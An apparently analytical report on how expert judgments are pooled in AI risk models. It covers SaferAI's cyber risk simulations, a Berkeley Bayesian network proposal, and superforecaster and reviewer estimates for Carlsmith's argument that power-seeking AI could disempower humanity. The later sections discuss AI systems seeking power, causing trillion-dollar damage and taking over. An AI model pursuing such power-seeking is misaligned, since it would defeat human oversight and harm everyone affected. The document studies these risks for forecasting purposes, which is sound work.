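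### How much difference does dependence make?

When a model adds quantities, positive dependence between them widens the spread of the total but doesn't change its mean. The total of two equally uncertain losses has a standard deviation 41 percent higher if they are perfectly correlated than if they are independent. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) studied the effect of dependence on projections of sea level rise in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. Experts judged how snow accumulation, ice discharge and meltwater run-off are related in Greenland and in West and East Antarctica. Including these relationships fattened the tails of the projections.

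The experts in that study also judged tail dependence, meaning how likely one quantity is to be extreme when another is. Correlation alone doesn't determine tail dependence. Kendall's rank correlation, for example, measures how often two quantities rank pairs of cases in the same order. If it is 0.5 and one quantity is in its top 1 percent, the other has a 27 percent chance of being in its own top 1 percent under a Gaussian copula and a 59 percent chance under a Gumbel copula, which links high values more tightly. A modeler who chooses the Gaussian copula out of habit could badly underestimate the chance of several things going wrong at once. Werner and colleagues cite the Gaussian copula's wide use in finance before the 2008 crash as an example of poor practice.

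An analyst who can't justify any copula can calculate bounds on the result instead. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, keeps what the analyst knows about each input and finds the lowest and highest results across all the ways the inputs could depend on each other. The test case was deciding how many animals in an imported herd to check for disease when infection rates, outbreak costs and test accuracy were uncertain. Iskandar compared eleven sets of assumptions and found that dependence materially changed the bounds and the estimates of extreme losses. Ignoring or simplifying dependence made the range of plausible outcomes look narrower.

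Suppose the analyst knew only that each of the two safeguards had a failure probability equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The mean risk could then be anything from 9 percent, if the two values always differ, to 41 percent, if they always match. But the analyst also knows which expert gave which answers, and these bounds don't use that information.

### Experts who skip nodes

Single-expert sampling requires an answer from every expert at every node. If experts skip one question in ten at random, only about three of nine will answer for all ten nodes. Mixed-expert sampling can still use the incomplete responses because it draws at each node from whoever answered.

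Suppose two experts give 0.9 for both safeguards and two give 0.1 for both. If all four experts answer for both safeguards, single-expert sampling gives 41 percent. Now suppose one of the pessimists skips safeguard B.

| How the analyst handles the gap | Mean probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| Drop the expert | 28% |
| Fill in the average of the other three answers for B | 29% |
| Copy the answer of the expert who agreed about A | 41% |

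Dropping the expert who skipped B removes half of the pessimists. Filling in the average answer, or a random colleague's, keeps the expert but weakens the link between A and B. Copying a similar expert's answer preserves the link but assumes that the missing answer would have followed the same pattern, which is reasonable if the expert ran out of time. If the expert skipped B because they knew nothing about it, their view of A may be a poor guide to B, and the average is easier to defend.

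Sometimes experts are deliberately asked about only some of the inputs. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* describes a health model in which geneticists estimated the accuracy of a genetic test and cardiologists estimated how a disease progresses. An analyst could draw one geneticist and one cardiologist per run, which preserves the links between inputs within each subject. The answers contain no information about links between the two subjects, so the analyst has to assume there are none or ask about them separately.

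### Unequal weights and small panels

Overall weights are easy to use in single-expert sampling, because the simulation draws experts with higher weights more often. Giving experts different weights at different nodes is harder. Suppose expert 1 deserves 75 percent of the weight on A and expert 2 deserves 75 percent on B. The same expert can then supply both answers in at most half of the runs. In the running example, using the same expert as often as the weights allow gives 25 percent, while drawing experts separately for A and B gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent.

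Weighting experts by performance can make the choice between single-expert and mixed-expert sampling irrelevant. In Cooke's Classical model, a widely used method, analysts weight experts by how well they answer test questions with known answers. Hartley and French report that most experts often get zero weight, and that in many cases one expert gets all the weight. When one expert has all the weight, the two sampling methods are identical, and the only covariance left is in that expert's own uncertainty.

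More simulation runs can't make up for a small panel. If experts' outputs have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the average of nine randomly chosen experts has a standard error of about 13 points, even after a million runs. High percentiles are especially sensitive to individual experts. Each of nine equally weighted experts supplies about 11 percent of the runs, so if one expert's outputs are all higher than everyone else's, that expert alone determines the 95th percentile. Rerunning the simulation leaving out one expert at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

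Small panels also make it hard to estimate correlations from the experts' answers. With nine experts, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.87. Single-expert sampling doesn't require this estimate, but it is still subject to the uncertainty because it uses the same few answers.

### Finding the node that matters most

Analysts often use a simulation to find which node contributes most to the uncertainty in the output, and Murray and colleagues suggest doing this to decide which estimates to improve. With mixed-expert sampling in the two-safeguard example, A alone explains 38 percent of the variance, B alone explains 38 percent, and their interaction explains the other 24 percent. With single-expert sampling, A and B each appear to explain all of it, because either value reveals which expert the run is using. The single-expert figures therefore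 can't be used to rank the nodes.

Settling the disagreement at one node and rerunning the model for every expert is more useful. If new evidence convinced both experts that B fails half the time, and neither changed their mind about A, their outputs would be 45 and 5 percent. The standard deviation would fall from 40 to 20 points. The mean would also fall, from 41 to 25 percent, even though the agreed value for B equals the experts' previous average.

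## How do current AI risk models combine their experts?

SaferAI, the nonprofit that ran the ransomware exercise described earlier, published its nine cyber risk models in December 2025. Each run of its simulations takes all its values from one expert, which is a form of output pooling. A month later, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed a network that pools the experts' judgments at each node. Regulators have not said which approach they prefer.

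### From attack steps to a distribution of losses

SaferAI's nine scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a state stealing secrets. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues went through the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK and kept a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack.

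Only the model of ransomware against small companies had a panel of human experts. For the other eight, the team prompted a language model to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists.

A computer program then fitted a curve to each human answer. If an expert's best guess for a step was 50 percent, and the expert was 80 percent confident that the true value lay between 20 and 90 percent, the program searched for a beta distribution that peaks near 50 percent and has about 80 percent of its area in that range. The PERT distributions for quantities can extend beyond the expert's lowest and highest plausible values, because few experts are certain that their range contains the true value.

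To save the experts' time, the team didn't ask how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time without it. The model therefore includes no expert disagreement about those steps, so they don't add to the difference between pooling before propagation and pooling after it.

The simulation starts from one of two fixed levels of AI capability. The first represents the best AI systems of October 2025, which solved 55 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems, and 12.5 percent of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The second represents a system that solves every task in both. Each run picks one of the nine experts with equal probability, draws a value for every node from that expert's curves, and multiplies the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage.

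Murray and colleagues point out that tying every node to a benchmark score captures some of the dependence between steps, because a more capable AI system would help with many of them. But the score links the nodes only when it varies, and both settings fix it. With the score fixed, a high value at one node goes with a high value at another mainly because of the choice of expert.

### What one-expert runs do to the results

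Murray and colleagues report uplift, the mean annual loss with AI divided by the mean annual loss without it. The nine experts estimated only the values with AI. The baseline values came mostly from historical data, and a single expert reviewed them. Disagreement among the nine can therefore raise the mean loss with AI without changing the baseline. If output pooling gives a higher mean loss than node pooling, the reported uplift rises in the same proportion.

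This excess could be large. Suppose eight of nine experts think AI will multiply each of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack by 1.5, while the ninth thinks it will multiply each by 5. Nobody expects the probability of success to change. The eight then expect total losses to rise by a factor of 3.4, and the ninth expects a factor of 125. Output pooling gives an uplift of 16.9, and node pooling gives 6.7. Under output pooling, 82 percent of the average loss comes from the ninth expert's runs, which make up a ninth of the total.

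The results from the human panel have a similar shape. The mean total loss was above the 75th percentile of the simulated values, so a minority of very high runs pulled it up. The distribution also became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI capability rose. The experts disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark task got harder, but their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly level. If the same experts tend to give high estimates for several quantities, the gap between pooling before and pooling after propagation probably widens for more capable AI.

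However, a skewed distribution doesn't prove that one or two experts dominate it. A single expert who is very unsure about three quantities will also produce a few very large totals when the simulation multiplies them. Computing a separate total for each of the nine experts would show how much of the skew comes from disagreement among them. The paper's main text gives results only for one-expert sampling, so it doesn't measure how much the order of pooling matters.

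The order also affects how confident an analyst can be in a claim. In their companion methodology paper, Murray and colleagues want risk models to support statements such as "we are 90 percent confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion." With nine equally weighted experts, one expert whose entire range falls below $1 billion limits that confidence to 8/9, or 89 percent. In mixed-expert runs, the simulation would combine that expert's low values with other experts' higher ones, and confidence could reach 90 percent. Such claims are about the average annual loss. The simulation doesn't model how losses vary from year to year, so it can't give the probability of an exceptionally bad year.

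Using one reviewer for the baseline hides any disagreement a panel would have had. The team tested its review process by replacing three of twelve probabilities with false ones and warning the reviewer that some values might be wrong, and the reviewer objected to all three. At the step where attackers run their own code, the team had changed its estimate from 50 to 85 percent, and the reviewer suggested 60. The test suggests that review can catch large errors, but also that a second person can easily differ from the team by ten points on a single step. If panel members had differed by this much on several steps, the baseline could have had a covariance of its own, which would change the uplift.

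### Other averages in the same project

The methodology paper has the same one-expert rule as the cyber paper. But the two papers also combine answers in other ways:

| Stage | Method | Where the pooling happens |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion between the two rounds | Median of the experts' answers | At each node |
| Total risk | One expert per run | On the output |
| Each factor's share of the uplift | Product of the factors' means | At each node |
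| Simulated experts, in the methodology paper | Average of five answers | At each node |

The median only guides the discussion and doesn't enter the simulation. The third row matters more because it means that pooling and propagation happen in a different order for the breakdown of the uplift than for the total.

To divide the uplift among the factors, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. It averages the effect of changing each factor over every order in which the factors could change. Because the factors multiply, the team works with logarithms, and each factor's share reduces to

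log(mean with AI / mean without AI)

Before rescaling, the shares add up to the logarithm of the node-pooled uplift. In the example with the outlying ninth expert, attackers, attempts and damage each rise by a factor of 1.89 on average, so each gets a one-third share. Together they account for an uplift of 6.7, but the simulation gives 16.9. The remaining factor of 2.5 arises because the same expert is high on all three, and the calculation assigns it to none of them. Since the team rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent, readers can't see that this factor is missing. The shares are useful for comparing how the average inputs changed, but they don't fully break down the change in risk.

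One-expert sampling also complicates the team's analysis of uncertainty. For each factor, the team measured how far the distribution of total risk shifts when the value of that factor is known. All four main factors contributed about equally. Their real contributions may be similar, but the sampling method also pushes the measured ones closer together. A run with a very high number of attackers is probably using an expert who expects a lot of attacks, and that expert's other answers may be high too. Each factor's measured contribution then includes some uncertainty that comes from the others.

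The treatment of simulated experts is less clear. The methodology paper takes the arithmetic mean of their five answers, which leaves no individual expert's answers to sample. The cyber paper states the one-expert rule without an exception for them. If the team did average them, it compared a human panel pooled after propagation with a simulated panel pooled before it. In the ransomware model, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated panel's. The difference in pooling may not explain much of this gap, because the simulated experts' answers for quantities were up to 70 percent lower. If two factors were each 70 percent lower, their product would be 91 percent lower.

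### One pooled distribution for each input

The Berkeley proposal takes a different view of the purpose of expert elicitation. In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues write that the goal is a single probability distribution representing the current state of expert opinion about an uncertain quantity. They would use that distribution as an input to a Bayesian network, which would estimate whether AI had pushed a risk past an agreed threshold, for example by giving probabilities that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

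In their worked example, which is phishing, the probability that an employee opens a malicious email depends on nodes such as the AI system's command of language and the quality of email filtering. The network is an illustration without elicited numbers, so nobody can yet calculate how much the order of pooling would change its output.

Pooling each input separately discards the record of which expert gave which answers, even if each node keeps a full distribution instead of just an average. For the two safeguards, each node's distribution puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1, whether one expert is pessimistic about both or each expert distrusts a different one. If the network treats the uncertainty at each node as independent, only the averages affect the result, so the probability of harm is 25 percent in both cases. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* also discards the distribution,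 passing only a single cautious estimate to the rest of the model.

A network with pooled inputs also updates less on new evidence, and Jackson and colleagues want theirs to update whenever an incident or a test result arrives. If safeguard A fails, B's failure probability rises from 50 to 82 percent in a network that keeps track of the experts, but stays at 50 percent in one with pooled inputs and no arrow between A and B. Pooling also prevents the analyst from trusting an expert less at one node because of a bad forecast at another.

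Pooling at the nodes still has a practical case. Jackson and colleagues want to combine expert opinion with benchmark results, incident records, threat reports and tests in which people try to make an AI model misbehave. Most of these sources inform only one or two nodes. For example, a record of how many phishing emails were sent last year provides no estimate of how well filters will work, so the analyst can't run the whole risk model on it. One-expert sampling works for SaferAI's ransomware panel because the same nine people estimated every factor put to the panel.

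A Bayesian network allows pooling before or after propagation, since both teams use one. An analyst could add a node representing which expert is right and connect it only to the nodes that rely on expert judgment. Measured data could then inform the other nodes as usual.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest weighting experts by their confidence, treating each expert's weight as the size of an imaginary dataset. An expert who gives a step a 20 percent chance of success, with a weight of 50, counts the same as a record of 50 attempts with 10 successes. If field data then show 30 successes in another 50 attempts, the combined estimate is 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. New evidence is easy to add as it arrives, and real data gradually outweigh the experts.

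Confident experts may not deserve the extra weight that confidence weighting gives them. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts in the ransomware panel gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore far from their colleagues without being noticeably less sure of themselves. They may have been right, since the group's average can be wrong, but confidence weighting would give them extra influence before anyone knew. SaferAI avoids this by weighting experts equally, although an overconfident outlier's estimates are still used in a ninth of the runs.

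### Correlated parameters and multiple models

Members of both teams later wrote a paper together after a workshop with 22 experts. In it, Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. They add that the number of possible correlations grows quickly as a model gains parameters.

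The criticism about independence applies to SaferAI's models. They use one expert per run, which preserves the differences between experts, but they still draw that expert's values independently of one another, so they miss any correlation in the expert's own uncertainty.

Modeling every correlation could make things worse, because the correlations are uncertain too. Jackson and colleagues warn that this extra uncertainty may defeat the purpose of adding them, and see this as a strong argument for models with few parameters. Fewer nodes would also usually reduce the gap between the two orders of pooling, but each expert would have to weigh more things at once. Murray and colleagues discuss the same trade-off in the methodology paper, where they warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different way of carrying them out. Combining their answers can then produce an incoherent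 scenario. Experts who estimate a broader step avoid this problem because they all judge the same outcome. The danger is greatest when one run mixes several experts' answers, which is another reason to keep each expert's answers together.

The workshop's participants largely agreed that the field should expect several models instead of one. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the models' results, as weather forecasters do with Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. This is output pooling with models in place of experts, and it is often the only option because a four-step attack chain and a twelve-node network may have nothing in common except the final number. One-expert sampling can be seen as a small ensemble of this kind, in which each of the nine experts supplies a model with the same structure and different numbers. Weather forecasters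 find out every day which models did well, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened provides few outcomes to learn from, so the weights stay close to where the analyst set them.

Averaging the outputs of several models doesn't undo node pooling inside them. Suppose two teams consult the same two experts about the two safeguards, and both pool at the nodes. Each team reports 25 percent, so the average of their results is also 25 percent. Jackson and colleagues say that confidence should increase when models built on different assumptions converge. Here the teams would agree because they used the same pooling method, and a third team that pooled the experts' outputs instead would report 41 percent.

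They also ask whether teams could build models from shared parts, such as a standard set of attacker steps. Murray and colleagues have a similar idea for their own models. Criminals who break into companies often sell the access, so the output of the model for stolen logins could become an input to the ransomware model. Either plan would complicate one-expert sampling. If different people answered for the two parts, no expert's answers would cover the whole chain, and the analyst would have to decide how to pair answers from different experts. If a shared part came with only pooled numbers, the analyst would have to pool at that point.

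### Biological risks and official guidance

Murray and colleagues designed their methodology for cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes something similar for biological misuse. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a Monte Carlo simulation would multiply the stages to get a distribution for the probability of success. An analyst could pool the experts after the multiplication, by using one expert's estimates for every stage in a run, or before it, by drawing each stage from a distribution that already combines the experts.

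Single-expert runs may be harder to arrange in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls for panels that include biosecurity specialists who can interpret benchmark results, experts on biological weapons who can judge whether a threat is realistic, and people who work in biodefense. Biology has no database of past attacks comparable to those in cybersecurity, so their answers would rest more on reasoning about events that have never occurred. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also expect fewer people to know both biology and AI than both cybersecurity and AI. If each specialist answers only for the stages they understand, no single expert will have a complete set of answers to run through the model. Asking everyone about every stage would complete each set, but many answers would come from people outside their field.

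Some risk assessments avoid precise probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that places AI risks in broad bands, with written assumptions for each. The order of pooling would matter less with such bands. For example, if one band ran from 10 to 100 percent, both 25 and 41 percent would fall in it. But two estimates on either side of a boundary would get different labels, however close they were, and the tenfold gaps that can arise in long chains would still cross a boundary.

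Rules for AI developers leave open whether to pool expert judgments before or after propagating them through a risk model. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what counts as "state of the art" risk modeling under the EU code. They find a similar lack of methodological detail in California's SB 53 and in the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul.

A company's disclosures could matter as much as the order of pooling it chooses. Participants in the workshop suggested that a model's structure is often more useful to share than its parameter values, which may be more sensitive. They favored giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public gets. But the structure isn't enough to check the order of pooling. An auditor who receives the diagram and the average answer at each node can reproduce the node-pooled result but can't calculate the output-pooled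 one. That requires each expert's answers, which the developer could supply without names as long as the auditor can see which ones came from the same person.

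## Why did superforecasters' premises multiply to 0.2 percent when their overall answer was 1 percent?

People who forecast AI catastrophe, like cyber risk modelers, must choose whether to pool their judgments before or after running them through a model. Two groups have published enough individual answers for anyone to try both. The forecasts in this section date from 2021 to 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. They show how groups combined their judgments and are not current estimates of the risk.

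Both groups were reviewing an argument by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it was that AI systems would seize power from humans by 2070 and so cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

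1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
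4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.1 percent, which he reported as about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent.

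### The Good Judgment exercise

Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 to Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one of them, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, first gave their probabilities independently in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and more superforecasters joined. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of the latest forecasts for each question.

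| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, and the last three much less likely. Their medians multiply to

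0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0021

or about 0.2 percent. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his account of the results, Carlsmith points out in a note that this differs from the 1 percent they gave for all six premises together.

A consistent forecaster's six answers would multiply to that forecaster's overall answer, but the product of a group's median answers can differ from its median overall answer, as the earlier examples showed. The spread of the forecasters' individual products also depends on whether the same people are optimistic or pessimistic throughout. Some forecasters may have given an overall answer that differs from the product of their own six answers.

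The public spreadsheet of results has individual answers for the solo round but only medians for the final round, so it can't show how much each cause contributed to the fivefold gap. The solo answers do show how large each effect was eight months earlier.

### Recalculating from the individual answers

Twenty of the 21 superforecasters gave a number for every premise. The exception, non-expert 8, skipped the premise on alignment difficulty and gave only upper limits or alternatives for the last two. These gaps hardly matter, because even with 100 percent for the missing premise, that forecaster's product would be below 0.0001 percent.

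The most pessimistic forecaster, non-expert 6, has premises that multiply to 0.85 × 0.95 × 1 × 1 × 0.20 × 0.99 = 16.0 percent. From highest to lowest, the 20 products are 16.0, 7.8, 2.8, 0.80, 0.50, 0.41, 0.38, 0.29, 0.23, 0.16, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.04 percent, followed by seven below 0.02 percent. The median, halfway between the tenth and eleventh, is 0.14 percent, and the mean is 1.5 percent.

Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, mostly philosophers and people working on AI risk, had answered a similar questionnaire. Open Philanthropy told them in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that it wanted only a "loose sense" of their views. Nine of the 12 gave all six numbers. Multiplying each reviewer's six numbers gives 43.5, 30.0, 11.4, 9.0, 3.5, 2.3, 0.5 and 0.4 percent, and about one in 4.5 million.

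The table uses only the complete sets of answers.

| | Superforecasters, medians | Superforecasters, means | Reviewers, medians | Reviewers, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 68.75% | 60.9% | 65% | 61.9% |
| Incentives | 87% | 79.4% | 80% | 67.2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 51.3% | 65% | 52.2% |
| High-impact failures | 32.5% | 32.8% | 63% | 57.6% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 18.1% | 50% | 53.3% |
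| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 60.6% | 90% | 83.8% |
| Node pooling (pool, then multiply) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 9.6% | 5.6% |
| Output pooling (multiply, then pool) | 0.14% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 11.2% |

With medians, node pooling gives the higher answer in both groups. For the superforecasters it is seven times as high, because many of them strongly doubted one premise, but not the same one. Eleven of the 20 gave some premise 5 percent or less. One doubted the timelines, another the difficulty of alignment, and several the high-impact failures or the disempowerment. A single very low answer makes a forecaster's product tiny, but only a minority strongly doubted any given premise, so no median fell below 13.5 percent.

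In the earlier round, the product of the premises' medians was 1.0 percent, higher than the median overall answer of 0.3 percent. In the final round, the product was 0.2 percent, lower than the median overall answer of 1 percent. The product fell mainly because the median for disempowerment dropped from 13.5 to 5 percent and the median for catastrophe from 76.5 to 40 percent. The reversal is hard to interpret because the group's membership also changed between rounds, but it is a reason not to treat the 0.2 percent as proof that breaking a question into steps always lowers the answer.

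### Were the pessimists pessimistic about everything?

With means, output pooling gives the higher answer in both groups, as expected if some people are pessimistic at most steps and others optimistic. For the superforecasters, though, the difference depends on Non-expert 6, who accounts for more than half of the sum of the 20 products. Without that forecaster, pooling before or after multiplying gives 0.7 percent, so there is little sign of a general tendency among the other 19.

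The tendency is clearer among the earlier reviewers. Output pooling gives twice the figure that node pooling does. A gap remains without Daniel Kokotajlo, whose estimate was the highest, though the figures fall to 7.1 percent for output pooling and 4.0 percent for node pooling. Kokotajlo was above the reviewers' median on all six premises. Nine people are a small sample, however, and Open Philanthropy didn't choose them to represent a wider population.

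These figures leave out three reviewers who didn't give complete answers for the six premises. The philosopher David Wallace gave no number for the last premise. An anonymous reviewer skipped the premise on alignment difficulty and gave only limits for several others. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replaced the six premises with three, at 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. His answers can't be pooled premise by premise with the other reviewers', but his final number can be. Leaving out the three reviewers excluded Soares, who was the most alarmed, and lowered the mean of the overall answers from about 15 to 11.2 percent.

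The last premise, that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, causes a different problem. The superforecasters' answers to it ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent, and Carlsmith thinks it is substantially a matter of ethics, on which he is less inclined to defer to forecasters. Someone who agrees could use the forecasts only up to disempowerment and supply their own answer to the last premise. The mean of the forecasters' individual products up to disempowerment is 1.9 percent, not far above the 1.5 percent for all six premises, because nearly all the forecasters with the highest products thought disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

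### Did the overall answers come from multiplying?

Eighteen of the 21 superforecasters gave a usable number for the overall probability in the solo round. Thirteen of these numbers match the product of the forecaster's own premise probabilities, allowing for rounding. Most of the group probably just multiplied, so their overall answers are not an independent check on their premises.

The other five are:

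| Superforecaster | Own product | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16.0% | 12% |

Four of the five gave an overall answer above their product. For all 18, the mean overall answer is 2.6 percent and the mean product is 1.6 percent, and nearly all of the difference comes from experts 4 and 9. The medians are much closer, at 0.25 and 0.20 percent.

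Some of these mismatches may come from misunderstandings. Expert 9's overall answer of 15 percent is higher than the 10 percent they gave the last premise, but the probability that all six premises are true can't exceed the conditional probability of any one of them. Perhaps expert 9 was thinking of AI catastrophes in general, or didn't treat the premises as conditional. Non-expert 10's overall answer was "20% or around 0%", which suggests that the wording confused others too.

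Expert 10's mismatch comes from averaging. This forecaster answered every question twice, using two definitions of what it means for an AI system to understand power, and Carlsmith published the average of each pair. Multiplying those averages is node pooling of one person's two sets of answers, so the product doesn't have to match the average of the two overall results.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

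In its survey, Good Judgment described the "multi-stage fallacy" and then asked forecasters whether the estimate they got by multiplying their premise probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given the whole scenario directly and, if so, in which direction. The spreadsheet has no column for their answers. Seventeen of the 21 individual reviews are public, and four AI experts, including expert 4, declined to publish theirs.

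Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the supposed error of listing several stages an outcome has to pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a small number. People can do this to almost any claim, including ones that turn out to be true. One cause is failing to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages. Someone judging a late stage should imagine that all the earlier ones have already occurred, and consider what they would have learned from that. The page's example is the forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's run for the Republican nomination. It suggests that Silver probably judged the later stages using his original view of Trump, without asking how Trump's earlier success would have changed it.

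This is the two-safeguard problem again, but with one forecaster torn between a gloomy and a hopeful picture of AI instead of two experts who disagree. If the forecaster doesn't give the gloomy picture more weight after supposing that each stage has occurred, the product will be too low. Pooling that person's estimates with other people's, before or after multiplying, won't correct the error.

The survey question also mentioned a second possible bias, reluctance to give any premise a suitably extreme probability. If six premises should each get 98 percent, they multiply to 89 percent, but a cautious person who gives each one 85 percent ends up with 38 percent.

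Soares raises the same concern in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He calls his own 77 percent a bit too low, probably because he made the estimate quickly and didn't properly allow for the fallacy. He also expects some catastrophes to bypass the premises, for example when someone accidentally deploys a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy. If he is right, the product can correctly answer Carlsmith's question and still understate the total risk from power-seeking AI.

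On the other hand, breaking a story into steps can show how many things have to go wrong, which a direct judgment may overlook. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises instead of six and again got about 5 percent, so the number of steps made little difference to his own estimate. We can't settle the dispute with the superforecasters' numbers, because most of their overall answers came from the same six premises.

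Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters a shorter chain of questions. Their median estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 was 40 percent. If AGI arrives by then, their median estimate was 6 percent that people losing control of it would cause human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200. These multiply to 2.4 percent, over ten times the 0.2 percent from the six premises. The longer deadline and different definitions could explain some of the difference. Carlsmith notes that the group also gave an 80 percent chance to the AI systems in his first premise, and he doubts whether those systems differ enough from AGI to justify the gap between 80 and 40 percent.

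### How two other groups combined their forecasts

Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, avoided the choice by asking its members about the whole outcome, after they had discussed Carlsmith's report section by section in weekly meetings. In September 2022, the group published a combined estimate of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. The 11 answers ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent. The group dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine.

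This is a logarithmic pool with the extremes removed. Like the median, it is still externally Bayesian for a yes-or-no question, because the same two forecasters drop out before and after an update. Removing the lowest answer also prevents a single zero from making the pooled probability zero. In the Good Judgment data, AI expert 2 gave disempowerment a zero.

Samotsvety's rule gives about 0.035 percent when applied to the 20 superforecasters' products. The mean of the same products is about 40 times as high, so the choice of averaging method matters more here than the order of pooling.

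The group's composition also matters. Five members of Samotsvety had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, before joining the group. Samotsvety calculated a separate combined estimate for these five, which was 14 percent.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, runs its full model separately for each forecaster. The model simulates how fast AI could automate AI research, and its inputs include growth in computing power and how quickly AI systems get better at choosing experiments. Some inputs come from data, but most are intuitive guesses. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), the forecasters present results from their own parameter settings and then say how far their overall views differ from those results.

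For one forecaster, the model gave a median of late 2030 for AI that can do all of a leading project's coding. He moved this to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also raised the chance of going from that milestone to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent, because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model over his own intuition.

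Forecasters can make these adjustments because each knows which assumptions went into their own result and can correct for what is missing. If the group had averaged its parameters and run the model once, nobody would have believed all the inputs, and it would be less clear whose judgment should correct the result. The update lists the forecasters' results separately instead of pooling them into one date.

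It does mention that GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, gives a date of 2034 for AGI when every parameter is set to its median. That calculation resembles multiplying the superforecasters' medians. If the parameters varied, the median of the dates GATE produced might not be 2034.

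## How did one survey of AI risk produce both 18.7 percent and 1.6 percent?

Carlsmith's six premises were also the basis of a survey. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker, held a contest for essays on AI risk. The fund put the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15 percent if anyone built AGI, and gave 3 percent as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, makes two estimates from the same 42 people's survey answers. Multiplying their average answers together gives 18.7 percent. Multiplying the answers within each of 5,000 random combinations, then averaging the results, gives 1.6 percent.

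Both figures use the geometric mean of odds. Averaging the survey responses before multiplying gives 18.7 percent, and averaging afterwards gives 1.6 percent. The author attributes the drop to uncertainty that other estimates ignore, but it depends heavily on the kind of average. With arithmetic means, the order makes almost no difference.

### Where 18.7 percent comes from

Respondents had to assume that AGI had been invented, so the survey left out Carlsmith's premise about timelines. It added a step to exclude cases in which someone deliberately gives an AI system a catastrophic task. The respondents came from online communities where many people worry about AI, and 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

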